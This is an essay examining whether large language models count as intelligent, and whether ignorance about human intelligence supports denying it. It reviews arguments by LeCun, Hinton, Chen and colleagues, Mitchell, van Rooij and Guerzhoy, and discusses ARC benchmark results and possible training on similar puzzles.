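He left Meta in November 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, which is trying to do this, and he will benefit if investors think LLMs have reached their limit. However, his opinion seems to have come before his financial interest. He was already making the argument in 2022, when he worked for Meta, and he says it made him unpopular there.

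Chen and colleagues, who think current LLMs are generally intelligent, require less of a world model. It only has to be able to predict what would happen if circumstances were different, and a chatbot can tell you what will happen if you leave a wet umbrella on a piano. LeCun also said he couldn't imagine building agents that can't predict the consequences of their actions, but coding agents that write new features and fix bugs already existed when he said it. Either these agents can predict some consequences or acting on a computer takes less foresight than he thinks.

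His point about robots is harder to answer, but it concerns human-level intelligence. A system that couldn't load a dishwasher could still be intelligent to some degree.

### Hinton's argument from prediction

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and other researchers at Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI, published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, about an early version of GPT-4. They gave the model odd tasks, such as drawing a unicorn with code and working out how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. They judged that it could reasonably count as an early, incomplete AGI. Outsiders couldn't repeat the tests because OpenAI had not released that version. The paper is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 later scored only 27% on the checklist by Hendrycks and colleagues.

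Hinton's more general argument for expecting such abilities is that predicting the next word really well requires understanding the text. He therefore rejects the objection that "it only predicts the next word". Ilya Sutskever, his former student and a co-founder of OpenAI, makes the same case with a detective novel. When the detective says "the murderer is" on the last page, one must have followed the plot to predict the next word. Mitchell quotes Sutskever's 2023 claim that a network trained this way is "learning a world model".

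Part of this must be right, because an LLM has too few weights to store all its replies, so it has to compute them. If it could correctly predict the product of any two six-digit numbers, for example, it would have to be multiplying in some form.

The weak point is the word "really". Training lowers the *average* error, and a model can have a low average while getting the hardest words wrong. Suppose that one word in a thousand takes real reasoning, and that a model gives the right word a probability of 0.01 where a good reasoner would give 0.9. By the measure of error in the first section, each of these words costs the model an extra

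ln(0.9 / 0.01) ≈ 4.5

That raises the average error over a thousand words by only 0.0045. So a fluent model might still reason badly, and we can find out only by testing its reasoning.

Mitchell and Krakauer give an example of a model using a shortcut to reach the right answer. BERT, an early Google language model, did nearly as well as people on a test in which it had to choose the statement that fitted an argument. One argument was that felons should be allowed to vote, because a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose the rights of a citizen for life. The choice was between "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". Researchers then found that words such as "not" helped predict the right answer. When they removed these clues from the test, BERT did no better than guessing.

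The result shows that predicting the right answer isn't proof of understanding unless someone has ruled out that the model relied on such clues. BERT is old by the field's standards, and later models may not use the same trick.

Hinton worked for Google until 2023, and Sutskever now runs Safe Superintelligence, an AI company. Mitchell also quotes Hinton's 2023 remark that AI systems would be "much more intelligent than us in the future". Hinton was forecasting superhuman machines there, while the argument from prediction is about whether present ones understand.

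### The case that general intelligence has arrived

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks make the boldest recent claim for LLMs in an invited opinion article, published as a *Nature* comment in February 2026. Erika Johnson, who described the comment for their university, quotes Chen's summary that insofar as individual humans have general intelligence, current LLMs do too.

They begin with what general intelligence doesn't require. It doesn't require perfection or mastery of every subject, because no person has either, and a system needn't work like a human brain or exceed human abilities. They see no sharp line between having general intelligence and lacking it, so they look for evidence of increasing strength instead of a single test:

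- At the Turing-test level, a system has basic literacy and can hold an adequate conversation.
- At the expert level, it wins gold medals at olympiads, solves doctoral-level problems in several fields, and reasons competently about creative and practical matters.
- At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They say that the best LLMs have reached the first two levels. They don't think it's fair to demand the third of machines, because hardly any humans reach it. On the Turing test, Johnson mentions an experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual human. Mitchell, quoted in Communications of the ACM, denies that LLMs have passed the test. In her view, Turing meant his game as a way of thinking about machine intelligence, not as a well-defined test.

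Much of the comment consists of answers to objections, and philosophers on Daily Nous soon objected to the answers:

| Objection to LLMs | Answer by Chen and colleagues | Rejoinder |
|---|---|---|
| They make up facts | People have false memories and biases too | Elisa Freschi: LLMs make kinds of mistake that people don't |
| They have no body | Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech | Will Conner: Hawking had a body and acted on his own goals, and a body matters because it provides feedback |
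| They have no goals of their own | An oracle that speaks only when asked could still be intelligent | Conner: forming new goals in new situations may be necessary for *general* intelligence |
| They need far more examples than a child | A chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took one year | Freschi: the gap is so large that children must be learning in a different way |
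| They have no model of the world | It is enough to answer "what if" questions correctly | Ali Hasan: this conflicts with Searle's argument and doesn't answer it |

The answer about chess masters is the least satisfactory. It shows that slow learners can become just as skilled, but by Chollet's definition the faster learner is still more intelligent, at least if both started with the same knowledge.

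The philosopher Daniel Story noticed a different problem with the answer about Hawking. Chen and colleagues use humans as their standard when they start from the common definition of a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Yet when critics mention tasks that involve movement, they call this an anthropocentric bias. Hector Zenil, a computer scientist at King's College London, complained more broadly to Nautilus that all current definitions of intelligence rely on what we perceive as human intelligence.

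They also reject the stochastic parrot objection, that LLMs merely recombine their training data and must therefore fail on new problems. Some critics put this by saying that the models only interpolate, meaning that they fill in gaps between examples they have seen. One commenter on Leiter Reports replied that this is hard even to define, and referred to a paper by LeCun and others. If we represent a text as a point with many coordinates, a new text lies between the old ones only if the old ones surround it. For points spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions, this becomes likely only when there are about

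2^(*d*/2) / *d*

old points. With 200 dimensions that is about 6 × 10^27, and real models use thousands of dimensions. In this sense nearly everything a network does with a new input goes beyond its examples. So the literal claim is false, though someone could still hold that the models cope only with problems *similar* to familiar ones, and that is a matter for tests.

Others object to the standard of comparison. Another commenter on Leiter Reports pointed out that LLMs have far more data, memory and energy than any person, and compared the exercise to firing a projectile from a huge cannon and announcing that we have achieved flight. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", which many readers take to mean something much more powerful than a system with a broad range of abilities. Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher,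 questioned the assumption that humans have general intelligence, an issue Chen and colleagues set aside without much argument.

### Whether behaviour is enough

Chen and colleagues say that we judge other people's intelligence from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and should judge machines in the same way. The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied on Daily Nous that we also know that other people have human brains and aren't, say, reading the answers from a phone. He compared this to recognising fruit, where a quick look is enough in a grocer's shop but wouldn't be if you knew that a lot of people had been making imitations.

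This is sound reasoning about evidence, and it has a simple formula:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(*E* | intelligent) / P(*E* | not intelligent)

where *E* is some piece of behaviour, such as writing a good essay, and P is its probability on each assumption. Suppose that an intelligent writer of either kind produces a good essay 90% of the time. An unintelligent person with no help might manage it 1% of the time, so a good essay multiplies the odds that the person is intelligent by 90. A machine built from billions of pages of human writing might produce a good essay 60% of the time without being intelligent, so the same essay multiplies its odds by only 1.5. These figures are made up, but they show how a critic can treat people and machines differently without being prejudiced.

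The same formula also limits the objection, because some achievements are much harder to fake than an essay and should raise the odds of intelligence even for a machine. When a commenter asked Maudlin whether good enough results could ever persuade him, he answered "No, of course not", because a big enough lookup table, like Block's, could produce them without intelligence. That answer doesn't follow from the comparison with fruit alone, since people can usually tell wax fruit from real fruit by biting it. It also needs the premise that intelligence requires a process suitably like ours.

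Salvaggio, a media researcher and artist, also thinks that behaviour is not enough. He writes that a model that passes the bar exam behaves *as if* it knows the law, and that saying it does know the law requires a further inference. He makes an exception for code, because behaving as if one can program is hard to distinguish from programming. But he doubts that the same is true of writing a study of police brutality, because a model has never felt a baton in its back. Many historians of policing haven't either, and we judge their books by the evidence in them. His example of a lonely person who finds comfort in a chatbot is stronger, since the person may want company and not just the right words, but it has more to do with consciousness than with intelligence.

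### Who has to prove what

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat both people and LLMs as black boxes, when only people are. He argues that we have no alternative explanation for intelligent behaviour in people because we don't fully understand how the human mind produces it. We do have one for LLMs, because we built them to predict tokens by statistical optimisation. He would accept that a machine was generally intelligent only on evidence that its known mechanism could not fully account for what it does.

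No machine could ever count as intelligent under Vannacci's rule, since everything a computer does can be explained by its mechanism. People would also seem to stop being intelligent under this rule if neuroscientists one day fully explained how brains produce behaviour. Describing how a model was trained also doesn't explain its particular abilities. Bergen told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems.

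The computer scientist Bertrand Meyer argues in *Yes, AI is intelligent. Prove me wrong* that modern AI shows so many signs of intelligence that the burden of proof falls on those who deny it. He says they should devise an experiment in which people succeed and the tools fail. He also criticises the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Roger Penrose, who says AI lacks consciousness and should be called "artificial cleverness".

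Meyer reasonably asks for a clear experiment, but he says in advance that stupid mistakes prove nothing. His example is Voltaire, who thought fossils were the remains of oysters that travellers had eaten at picnics. Sceptics have produced experiments at which people succeed and models fail. If neither successes nor failures can count against his view, he can't reasonably ask sceptics to prove it wrong.

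### Uneven abilities and missing parts

Mitchell thinks LLMs fail differently from people. She says they have "jagged intelligence", meaning they are excellent at some problems and surprisingly bad at similar ones. A person who can do advanced mathematics can also do primary-school sums, but a model that can do the first sometimes fails at the second. It may answer a question perfectly and then struggle when the same question is worded differently, or summarise a book that doesn't exist as confidently as one that does. She takes these errors as evidence that any models of the world LLMs have are unlike ours.

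She traces the difference to how people learn. People are curious, intervene in the world to see what happens, have bodies, and care about the consequences of what they do. An LLM learns none of this from predicting words. Sutskever, who believes LLMs have learned a good deal about the world, agrees that there is a difference, and said in late 2025 that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

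David Duffy, another commenter on Daily Nous, compared the models' failings to neurological deficits in people, such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which damages memory. He doubted that having such deficits means a person lacks general intelligence. A commenter called nikolasdi gave a good answer to this kind of comparison, which is that a philosophy professor can usually tell you which of her answers are shaky, and her errors will probably be among those, but an LLM's errors turn up anywhere. This makes an LLM harder to rely on than a person who makes the same number of errors. It doesn't make the LLM unintelligent, and Mitchell doesn't claim that it does. She writes that AI systems' intelligence "is not human", and so concedes that they have some.

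Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that today's systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI and that one or two more breakthroughs might be needed. He listed the missing abilities as learning from a few examples, continuing to learn, and better long-term memory, reasoning and planning. He put the chance of AGI within the decade at 50%. His rivals praise LLMs more highly. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the same meeting that models would do Nobel-level research in several fields within two years. Hassabis's modesty isn't necessarily against his interests, even though he is in charge of Gemini and so has a reason to praise LLMs, because Google also sells other products and can wait for a breakthrough.

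Hassabis and Chen's group disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with *all* the cognitive capabilities that humans have, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. No single human has all of those. Chen and colleagues compare an LLM with an individual person, while Hassabis compares it with the whole of humanity, so both could be right about the same model.

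### How often experts appeal to ignorance

Prominent experts who deny that LLMs are intelligent rarely say it is because nobody understands human intelligence, although people often claim that this is their reason.

| Expert | Field | Commercial interest | Question addressed | Is ignorance of human intelligence part of the argument? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and Krakauer | Computer science; evolution of intelligence | Declared none in 2023 | Understanding | No, though they say scientists still dispute what concepts are |
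| Bender and Koller | Computational linguistics | None stated | Understanding | No |
| Gopnik and Farrell | Psychology; political science | None stated | Whether "intelligent" is the right category at all | No |
| LeCun | Computer science | Founded a company that builds an alternative to LLMs | Human level | No |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Computer science | Worked for Microsoft | Human level | No |
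| Hinton | Computer science | Worked for Google until 2023 | Understanding | No |
| Sutskever | Computer science | Runs an AI company | Understanding | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Philosophy, computer science, linguistics | None stated | Human level | No |
| Maudlin | Philosophy | None stated | Some degree of intelligence | In passing |
| Salvaggio | Media research and art | None stated | Some degree of intelligence, and human level | No |
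| Vannacci | Pharmacology | None stated | Human level | Yes, with a claim to know how LLMs work |
| Meyer | Software engineering | Is writing a book about AI | Some degree of intelligence | No, he mentions it but argues the opposite |
| Hassabis | AI and neuroscience | Runs Google DeepMind | Human level | No |

The table lists these people because they are prominent or took part in a prominent dispute, so the proportions can't be used to estimate what researchers in general think. The best-known sceptics, Bender and LeCun, claim to know what the models lack, and don't argue from gaps in our knowledge of people.

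Cameron Jones, a cognitive scientist who has run Turing tests on LLMs, told Communications of the ACM that "we have a really poor understanding of what intelligence is in humans", and that he would be surprised if we settled the question sooner for models. That is a reason to leave open whether models are intelligent, and he does not use it to argue that they aren't.

An expert's argument may also rest on ignorance that the expert doesn't mention. In September 2026 Undark magazine published Sara Talpos's interviews with five experts on whether AI can ever match human intelligence. Downes, who writes about learning and technology and thinks human and machine intelligence are fundamentally the same, comments on the interviews in *What Does the ‘I’ in AI Really Mean?* (2026). He reports that the experts mostly considered the two fundamentally different but gave little insight into what makes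 them different. Bender, for example, said that people attach meaning to words, and Downes suspects that the experts don't know how people do this. He may be right, but Bender's octopus argument requires only that people have had some contact with coconuts and the octopus has not, so it works without an explanation of how people attach meaning to words.

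## Whether ignorance about human intelligence supports the verdict

It is hard to find an expert who argues in print that LLMs are not intelligent on the grounds that nobody understands human intelligence. That doesn't make the argument bad, and its premise is largely true. *The New Associationism* (2026), a paper on what psychologists can learn from AI, accepts that we have no well-developed theory of human learning, which is only one part of intelligence.

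Our ignorance of human intelligence doesn't by itself show that LLMs are not intelligent. Doctors relieved pain with aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane worked out in 1971 how it does so. An argument from ignorance works only when we would probably know about the thing if it were there. If you look round the kitchen and see no elephant, you can conclude that there isn't one, because elephants are hard to miss. Anyone who argues from our ignorance of human intelligence therefore needs a further premise to connect it with LLMs. The obvious candidates are that nobody can build what they don't understand, that nobody can recognise what they don't understand, and that LLMs work differently from people.

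### Building what nobody understands

1. Nobody can build something without understanding it.
2. Nobody understands intelligence.
3. People built LLMs.
4. Therefore LLMs are not intelligent.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but people have often built things without understanding them.

- Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712. Sadi Carnot published the book that founded thermodynamics, the theory of heat and work, more than a century later.
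- Shepherds bred dogs that were good at herding sheep, which takes some intelligence, with no theory of heredity or of how a dog's brain works.
- Evolution produced human intelligence, and evolution doesn't understand anything.

Evolution shows that a great many small changes, with some process that keeps the better ones, can take the place of understanding, although evolution isn't a builder and had billions of years. Breeders use this method on purpose. The developers of an LLM do something similar when they adjust its weights to reduce its errors. They have to understand how to make the adjustments, but not what the network ends up doing.

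The premise is much closer to the truth for programs that people write by hand. McCarthy (2007), in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, wrote that programs have the abilities whose mechanisms their designers understand well enough to put in. One example was MYCIN, a program from 1974 that diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood. Within its limits it did better than practising doctors, but it had no information about patients, hospitals or death, although the specialists who advised its programmers knew about all three. Many such "expert systems" later failed, and Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, explains that the experts who supplied the rules relied on common sense that they weren't aware of using.

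McCarthy also mentioned the board game Go. Human players divide the board into regions, analyse each one and consider how they affect one another. Programmers didn't know how to make a computer do this, and the Go programs of 2007 were very bad. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its designers gave it a method of searching through possible moves and trained its networks on human games and on games it played against itself, without first working out how people divide the board. AlphaGo's success shows that a program can acquire an ability that its designers couldn't have written down, though it doesn't show that LLMs are intelligent.

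Even researchers who want machines to imitate people don't insist that AI be developed that way. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) recommends reverse-engineering human intelligence but calls it "perfectly reasonable" to develop AI without drawing on psychology or neuroscience.

Ignorance about intelligence does make failure to build it more likely. Mitchell quotes the AI researcher Terry Winograd, who in 1977 compared his field to medieval alchemy because its members were mixing things together to see what happened. Alchemists never made gold, but in 1669 one of them, Hennig Brand, discovered phosphorus when he boiled down urine in the hope of making gold. LLM developers, who trained their networks to predict text and get right answers, may also have made something useful that isn't what a sceptic would call intelligence. But we have to examine the models to find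 out, just as someone would have had to examine Brand's substance to learn what it was, however little chemistry he knew.

### Recognising what nobody can define

1. Nobody can tell whether something is intelligent without a theory of intelligence.
2. Nobody has such a theory.
3. Therefore nobody can tell whether LLMs are intelligent.
4. Therefore LLMs are not intelligent.

The first two lines support the third, but the last line contradicts it, because anyone who says that LLMs are not intelligent is claiming to be able to tell. If the premises are true, the right response is to suspend judgement, since they count as much against a confident "no" as against a confident "yes".

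The premise that recognising something requires a theory of it is doubtful. People could recognise water long before anyone knew that it consists of hydrogen and oxygen. Rapaport likewise distinguishes what intelligence is from how to detect it. Scientists who study animals have had to work with this distinction. According to *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025), cognition is notoriously hard to define, but researchers have looked for it in apes, birds and dolphins, then in bees and octopuses, and lately in plants, bacteria and slime moulds. The paper proposes that people who study cognition in AI should learn from these researchers.

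Above all, they can learn how to design controls. In the early 1900s a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst didn't need a theory of intelligence to show that Hans couldn't do arithmetic. He had people ask Hans questions whose answers they didn't know, and Hans got most of them wrong. Hans had been watching for the slight movements that people made when he reached the right number.

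The same approach can give a positive result. In some experiments, crows dropped stones into a tube of water to raise food floating out of reach. When researchers offered them a tube of water and a tube of sand, the crows mostly chose the water, so they had learned more than a habit of dropping stones into tubes.

We can recognise intelligence in other people without a theory of it, and even small children do. But we rely partly on other people being like us, which doesn't help with a machine or an octopus. Unlike an octopus, an LLM may have learned from a text that contains the very problem a researcher gives it, or one much like it. This makes an LLM harder to test than an animal in one respect, but the lack of a theory doesn't cause that difficulty.

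McCarthy also thought that we don't fully understand intelligence, but he was still willing to call some machines partly intelligent. He wrote that "we understand some of the mechanisms of intelligence and not others", and that "Is this machine intelligent?" is not a yes-or-no question, because a machine can have some of the mechanisms and lack others. He thought that programs that did impressive things using only the mechanisms we understand should count as "somewhat intelligent". He had in mind programs that people had designed, so his conclusion doesn't automatically apply to LLMs, whose developers know much less about how the models produce their answers.

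### Working differently from people

1. We know how LLMs work.
2. They do not work as people do.
3. Only something that works as people do can be intelligent.
4. Therefore LLMs are not intelligent.

This argument is also valid, but it relies on knowledge of both LLMs and people rather than on ignorance. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody understands human intelligence. Vannacci, for example, claimed to know how LLMs work but not how people do. Even the premise that we know how LLMs work is only partly true, since developers know more about how they train a network than about what it computes.

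Still, one can know that two things work differently without fully understanding either. Someone who has never opened a watch can tell that it doesn't work like an hourglass, and it is just as obvious that children don't learn to talk by reading billions of pages. *The New Associationism* accepts that today's AI systems differ profoundly from human minds in their training and functioning. But it treats them as possible models of human learning precisely because we have no good theory of how humans learn, whereas the popular argument draws a quite different conclusion from the same ignorance.

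Knowing which differences matter is much harder. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, give the example of sorting. One card player may sort a hand by inserting each card in the right place, and another by swapping neighbouring cards until none are out of order. A computer, or even a system of water pipes, could use either method. Van Rooij and her colleagues take this as a warning to psychologists that a machine may behave like a person and work quite differently. The example is also a warning to sceptics, because a player who uses a different method has still sorted the cards.

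Concluding that LLMs aren't intelligent therefore requires a criterion that accepts only humanlike mechanisms. McCarthy would have rejected that criterion, since he thought it very likely that an AI's mechanisms could usefully be organised differently from ours. Mitchell is more cautious. She points to evidence that human thinking depends on emotions, desires, a sense of self and a body, and says it is not at all clear that these can be separated. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a report on a workshop where she spoke, warns against hastily treating such features as human quirks, since any generally intelligent system might need them to some degree.

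Some features of the human eye are important for sight, and others are quirks. Human and octopus eyes evolved separately, and both have a lens, which suggests that a lens is very useful for seeing clearly. The human eye also has a blind spot, which is only a quirk, since the octopus eye lacks one. Someone who had studied only human eyes could not have told which of these features was important. We are in much the same position with intelligence, because human intelligence is the only kind at its level that we know. Our ignorance is therefore a reason to doubt the premise that only something that works as people do can be intelligent.

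### Whether human behaviour is too complex to copy

Some scholars argue that nobody could build a machine with human intelligence, or at least not in any reasonable time. If they are right, it doesn't matter that people have built steam engines without understanding them.

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith make an argument of this kind in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. According to *Considering Counterarguments on the Singularity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, they argue that human intelligence is a complex system, meaning that its many parts interact in ways that are hard to predict, as in a city or the climate. They say we lack the mathematics to model complex systems in general, so we can't model human intelligence. The post replies that people created the internet and the global economy without being able to model those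 accurately either.

A commenter under the post thought this reply missed the point and restated the argument. The commenter argued that a neural network works only if its training data vary in the same way as the data it is later used on. But human behaviour has no fixed distribution, meaning no stable pattern of how often each thing happens, so no set of examples can represent it. On this version, the limit would remain however much we understood about human intelligence, so the argument doesn't rest on ignorance.

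This argument is more interesting, but people don't have a representative sample of the future either. Someone who moves to a foreign country or lives through a revolution has to rely on experience of different conditions. The argument therefore also needs the claim that a network, unlike a person, can't cope with anything that differs much from its training data. That claim is about what networks can do, and people can test it. The argument also concerns machines that match people in general, and the commenter doubted that an accurate model of human intelligence was necessary, since an approximate one might be good enough.

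Rapaport writes that there is no general agreement on Landgrebe and Smith's arguments, and no accepted proof that any essential part of cognition is beyond computers, with the possible exception of conscious experience. Concluding from the lack of a proof that computers can do everything people can would be another argument from ignorance.

### A proof that learning to be humanlike takes too long

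Van Rooij and colleagues go further and offer a mathematical proof. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to use machine learning to make a program that behaves like a person. She can collect examples of situations and of what people did in them. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit, for which

P(*A*(*s*) is in *B*(*s*)) ≥ |*B*(*s*)| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

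- *s* is a situation, described by a string of *n* bits, and *A*(*s*) is what the program does in it.
- *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*(*s*) is the set of those that a person might show in that situation. The fraction |*B*(*s*)| / |*B*| is therefore how often a program would seem human if it chose at random.
- ε(*n*) is the margin by which the program must beat chance. It may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than 1/*n*^*d* for some fixed number *d*.

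This is a very low standard. If there are ten possible behaviours and a person might show two of them, random choice succeeds 20% of the time, and a program that succeeded 21% of the time could be good enough. Ingenia doesn't even have to find such a program every time, as long as her chance of finding one isn't negligible.

Van Rooij and colleagues also make her task easier by assuming that her data contain no errors and that she can use any machine learning method, including those that nobody has invented yet. They further assume that human thinking is a form of computation, which guarantees that a suitable program exists.

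They then prove that the task is intractable. Under a standard assumption in computer science, this means that the time any general method needs grows faster than any fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. For example, a method that took 2^*n* steps would need about a thousand steps for *n* = 10, but for *n* = 100 it would need about 40,000 years on a computer that performed a billion billion steps a second.

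The proof works by contradiction. It uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, in which someone receives pairs, each with a string of bits and a single bit. Either a short, fast program can predict the single bit perfectly from the string, or no short program can do noticeably better than chance. The problem is to decide which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable. Suppose that Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning.

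1. She gives her method the pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance, as if they were situations and human behaviours.
2. The method produces a program, and she tests it on fresh pairs.
3. She repeats this several times and keeps the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats chance, then a perfect program must exist. If it doesn't, then probably none does.

A fast method would let her solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara showed to be impossible, so she can't have one. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which looks human until somebody tests it rigorously. They apply this to single abilities such as language and reasoning as well as to whole minds.

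### What the proof leaves out

The first step is the weak point. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy objects that the pairs in Perfect-vs-Chance have nothing to do with human behaviour. He points out that the proof allows any data a computer could generate quickly, including data scrambled by a cryptographic function, from which nobody could learn anything. Human behaviour is far more orderly. When people play chess, for example, their moves nearly always obey the rules. The proof doesn't rule out a method that learns well from human behaviour but is useless on scrambled data.

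Guerzhoy shows that the proof is flawed by applying it to other tasks. If it were sound, learning to classify the photographs in ImageNet would be intractable, but a neural network learned to do this in 2012. Even learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones would be intractable.

The proof is about the worst case, and a kind of problem can be very hard in the worst case but manageable in practice. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) gives an example. In 1992 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is intractable, in general, to decide whether a network with only two hidden units and one output unit can classify a given set of examples correctly. Developers now train vastly larger networks. The theorem still holds, but the paper points out that it doesn't mean every set of examples people meet in practice is hard. McCarthy had noticed that people often quickly solve particular problems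 of a type that is hard in the worst case, though they have no quick method for all of them.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) contains a simple theorem that shows why one has to say which tasks or data one means. Suppose a system scores 0.95 at translation, 0.9 at arithmetic and 0.1 at chess. Its average depends on how often each task comes up. The highest score it can be guaranteed for every possible mixture of tasks is 0.1, because one mixture consists only of chess. By that standard, a person who can't read Chinese would score close to zero if one of the mixtures consisted only of Chinese texts.

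Van Rooij and colleagues believe that their generous assumptions make Ingenia's problem easier than the real one, so the real problem must be at least as hard. Guerzhoy replies that they made Ingenia's problem harder in another way, by requiring her method to work on data that no human would produce.

He considers a possible repair to the proof. People can carry out complicated procedures with pen and paper, including encryption, so some human behaviour might be as hard to learn from as scrambled data. But learning may become easier if the data include the intermediate steps. If the data leave out something essential, such as a secret key, the task becomes impossible, but this is uninteresting because another person couldn't predict the result either.

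A repaired proof would probably also have to account for inductive biases, which are a learner's built-in preferences for some patterns over others. The first networks to do well on photographs, for example, had a design suited to images. Children learn to behave like the people around them in less than twenty years, presumably because human brains start out with suitable biases. Engineers may not find equally good ones. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable.

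If the argument were successfully repaired, it would show that LLMs can't learn to behave like people. That wouldn't settle whether they are intelligent, because a cat doesn't behave like a person and is still intelligent to some degree.

### Ignorance and overconfidence

In her 2021 essay, written before ChatGPT, Mitchell uses our limited understanding of intelligence to explain why people keep making overconfident predictions about AI, though her title could be mistaken for a version of the popular claim. Herbert Simon predicted in 1960 that machines would be capable of any human work within twenty years. In 1961 Claude Shannon predicted something not far from the robots of science fiction within ten or fifteen years.

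She thinks one cause is the habit of treating every success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence. The engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Another cause is that we don't notice how hard it is to do the things we find easy. The roboticist Hans Moravec found it comparatively easy to get computers to do well on adult intelligence tests, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. He thought this was because those skills had evolved over a billion years, while deliberate reasoning is only a thin layer on top.

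Mitchell also wrote that the systems of 2021 didn't understand their data in the human sense, but she based this on their mistakes. They failed unpredictably in unfamiliar situations, and changes to a picture that no person would notice could fool them. Better machines could change this evidence, though they wouldn't fill a gap in psychology.

McCarthy drew a similarly limited conclusion. In 2007, most AI researchers believed that human-level intelligence would require new fundamental ideas, and he inferred that nobody could predict when it would arrive. His conclusion applies to pessimistic predictions as well as optimistic ones, and experts have lately been more inclined to underestimate progress than to overestimate it.

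### What ignorance does support

Not knowing what intelligence requires should make people less sure of any verdict on LLMs. Suppose that Anna thinks there is a 50% chance that intelligence requires a humanlike process. If it does, she gives LLMs only a 5% chance of being intelligent, and if it doesn't, she gives them 80%. Her overall estimate is then

0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.425

or about 43%. To be 90% confident that LLMs are not intelligent, she would have to be about 93% sure that intelligence requires a humanlike process. These numbers are invented, but they show what is wrong with the word "because" in the popular claim. Somebody with Anna's views can be confident that LLMs aren't intelligent only by claiming to know a good deal about intelligence.

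Ignorance also makes tests designed for people less informative about machines, because we can't predict which abilities that go together in people will also go together in a machine. McCarthy's example was digit span, the number of digits someone can repeat after hearing them once. It is a rough sign of a child's other mental abilities, perhaps because it measures how much information the child can handle at once. But a very simple computer can repeat a million digits and do nothing else of interest. Similarly, we know what a high mark in a law exam usually means for a law student, but we have to find out separately what it means for an LLM.

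Low scores can also mislead. Chatbots used to be notoriously bad at counting the letters in a word. A ten-year-old who couldn't do this would worry her teachers, but an LLM receives text as tokens rather than individual letters, so its mistakes may have had more to do with that format than with how well it can reason.

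## How models do on new problems, in tests and in use

Generalization, adaptability and reasoning were the most popular criteria in the survey by Højer and colleagues, which closed in January 2025. Models have since improved greatly on tests of all three, though people disagree about how much the tests prove.

### Puzzles with a hidden rule

The best-known test of generalization is Chollet's ARC. A typical puzzle shows three pairs of small coloured grids. In each pair, the first grid might contain blue outlines, some closed and some with a gap, and the second shows the same outlines with the closed ones filled with red. The solver then gets another first grid, with new shapes, and has to produce the matching second grid with every cell right. Knowing history or vocabulary doesn't help, and neither does remembering earlier puzzles, because each puzzle has its own rule.

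In March 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles often combine several rules. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people need about 30 seconds for an original puzzle and about 300 for a new one. The foundation tested the new puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure all of them were solvable.

OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, and GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% that November.

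The foundation suspects that some of this improvement came from training on similar puzzles. A model receives each puzzle as a grid of digits, each of which stands for a colour. In its working on one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta, although the prompt neither gave the colour code nor named the test. Its training data had therefore evidently included ARC material, though it may not have included the private puzzles that the foundation uses for scoring. But a developer can make even the private puzzles largely familiar to a model by having it generate millions of similar ones, solve them, and learn from the solutions that a program confirms.

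Someone who works through a thousand practice papers before an aptitude test may also get a better mark without becoming any cleverer. So a sceptic can accept the 92.5% score but deny that the puzzles were still new to the model in the way Chollet intended. A defender can reply that the model had to find rules it hadn't seen, which is generalization, though of a narrower kind.

The foundation's annual contest rules out leaked answers as an explanation. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered that year and that the best scored 24% on private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. A year later, four teams passed 85% and the winner reached 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The winning programs can run offline, but people designed them to solve ARC puzzles, so some of the credit for generalizing belongs to the designers.

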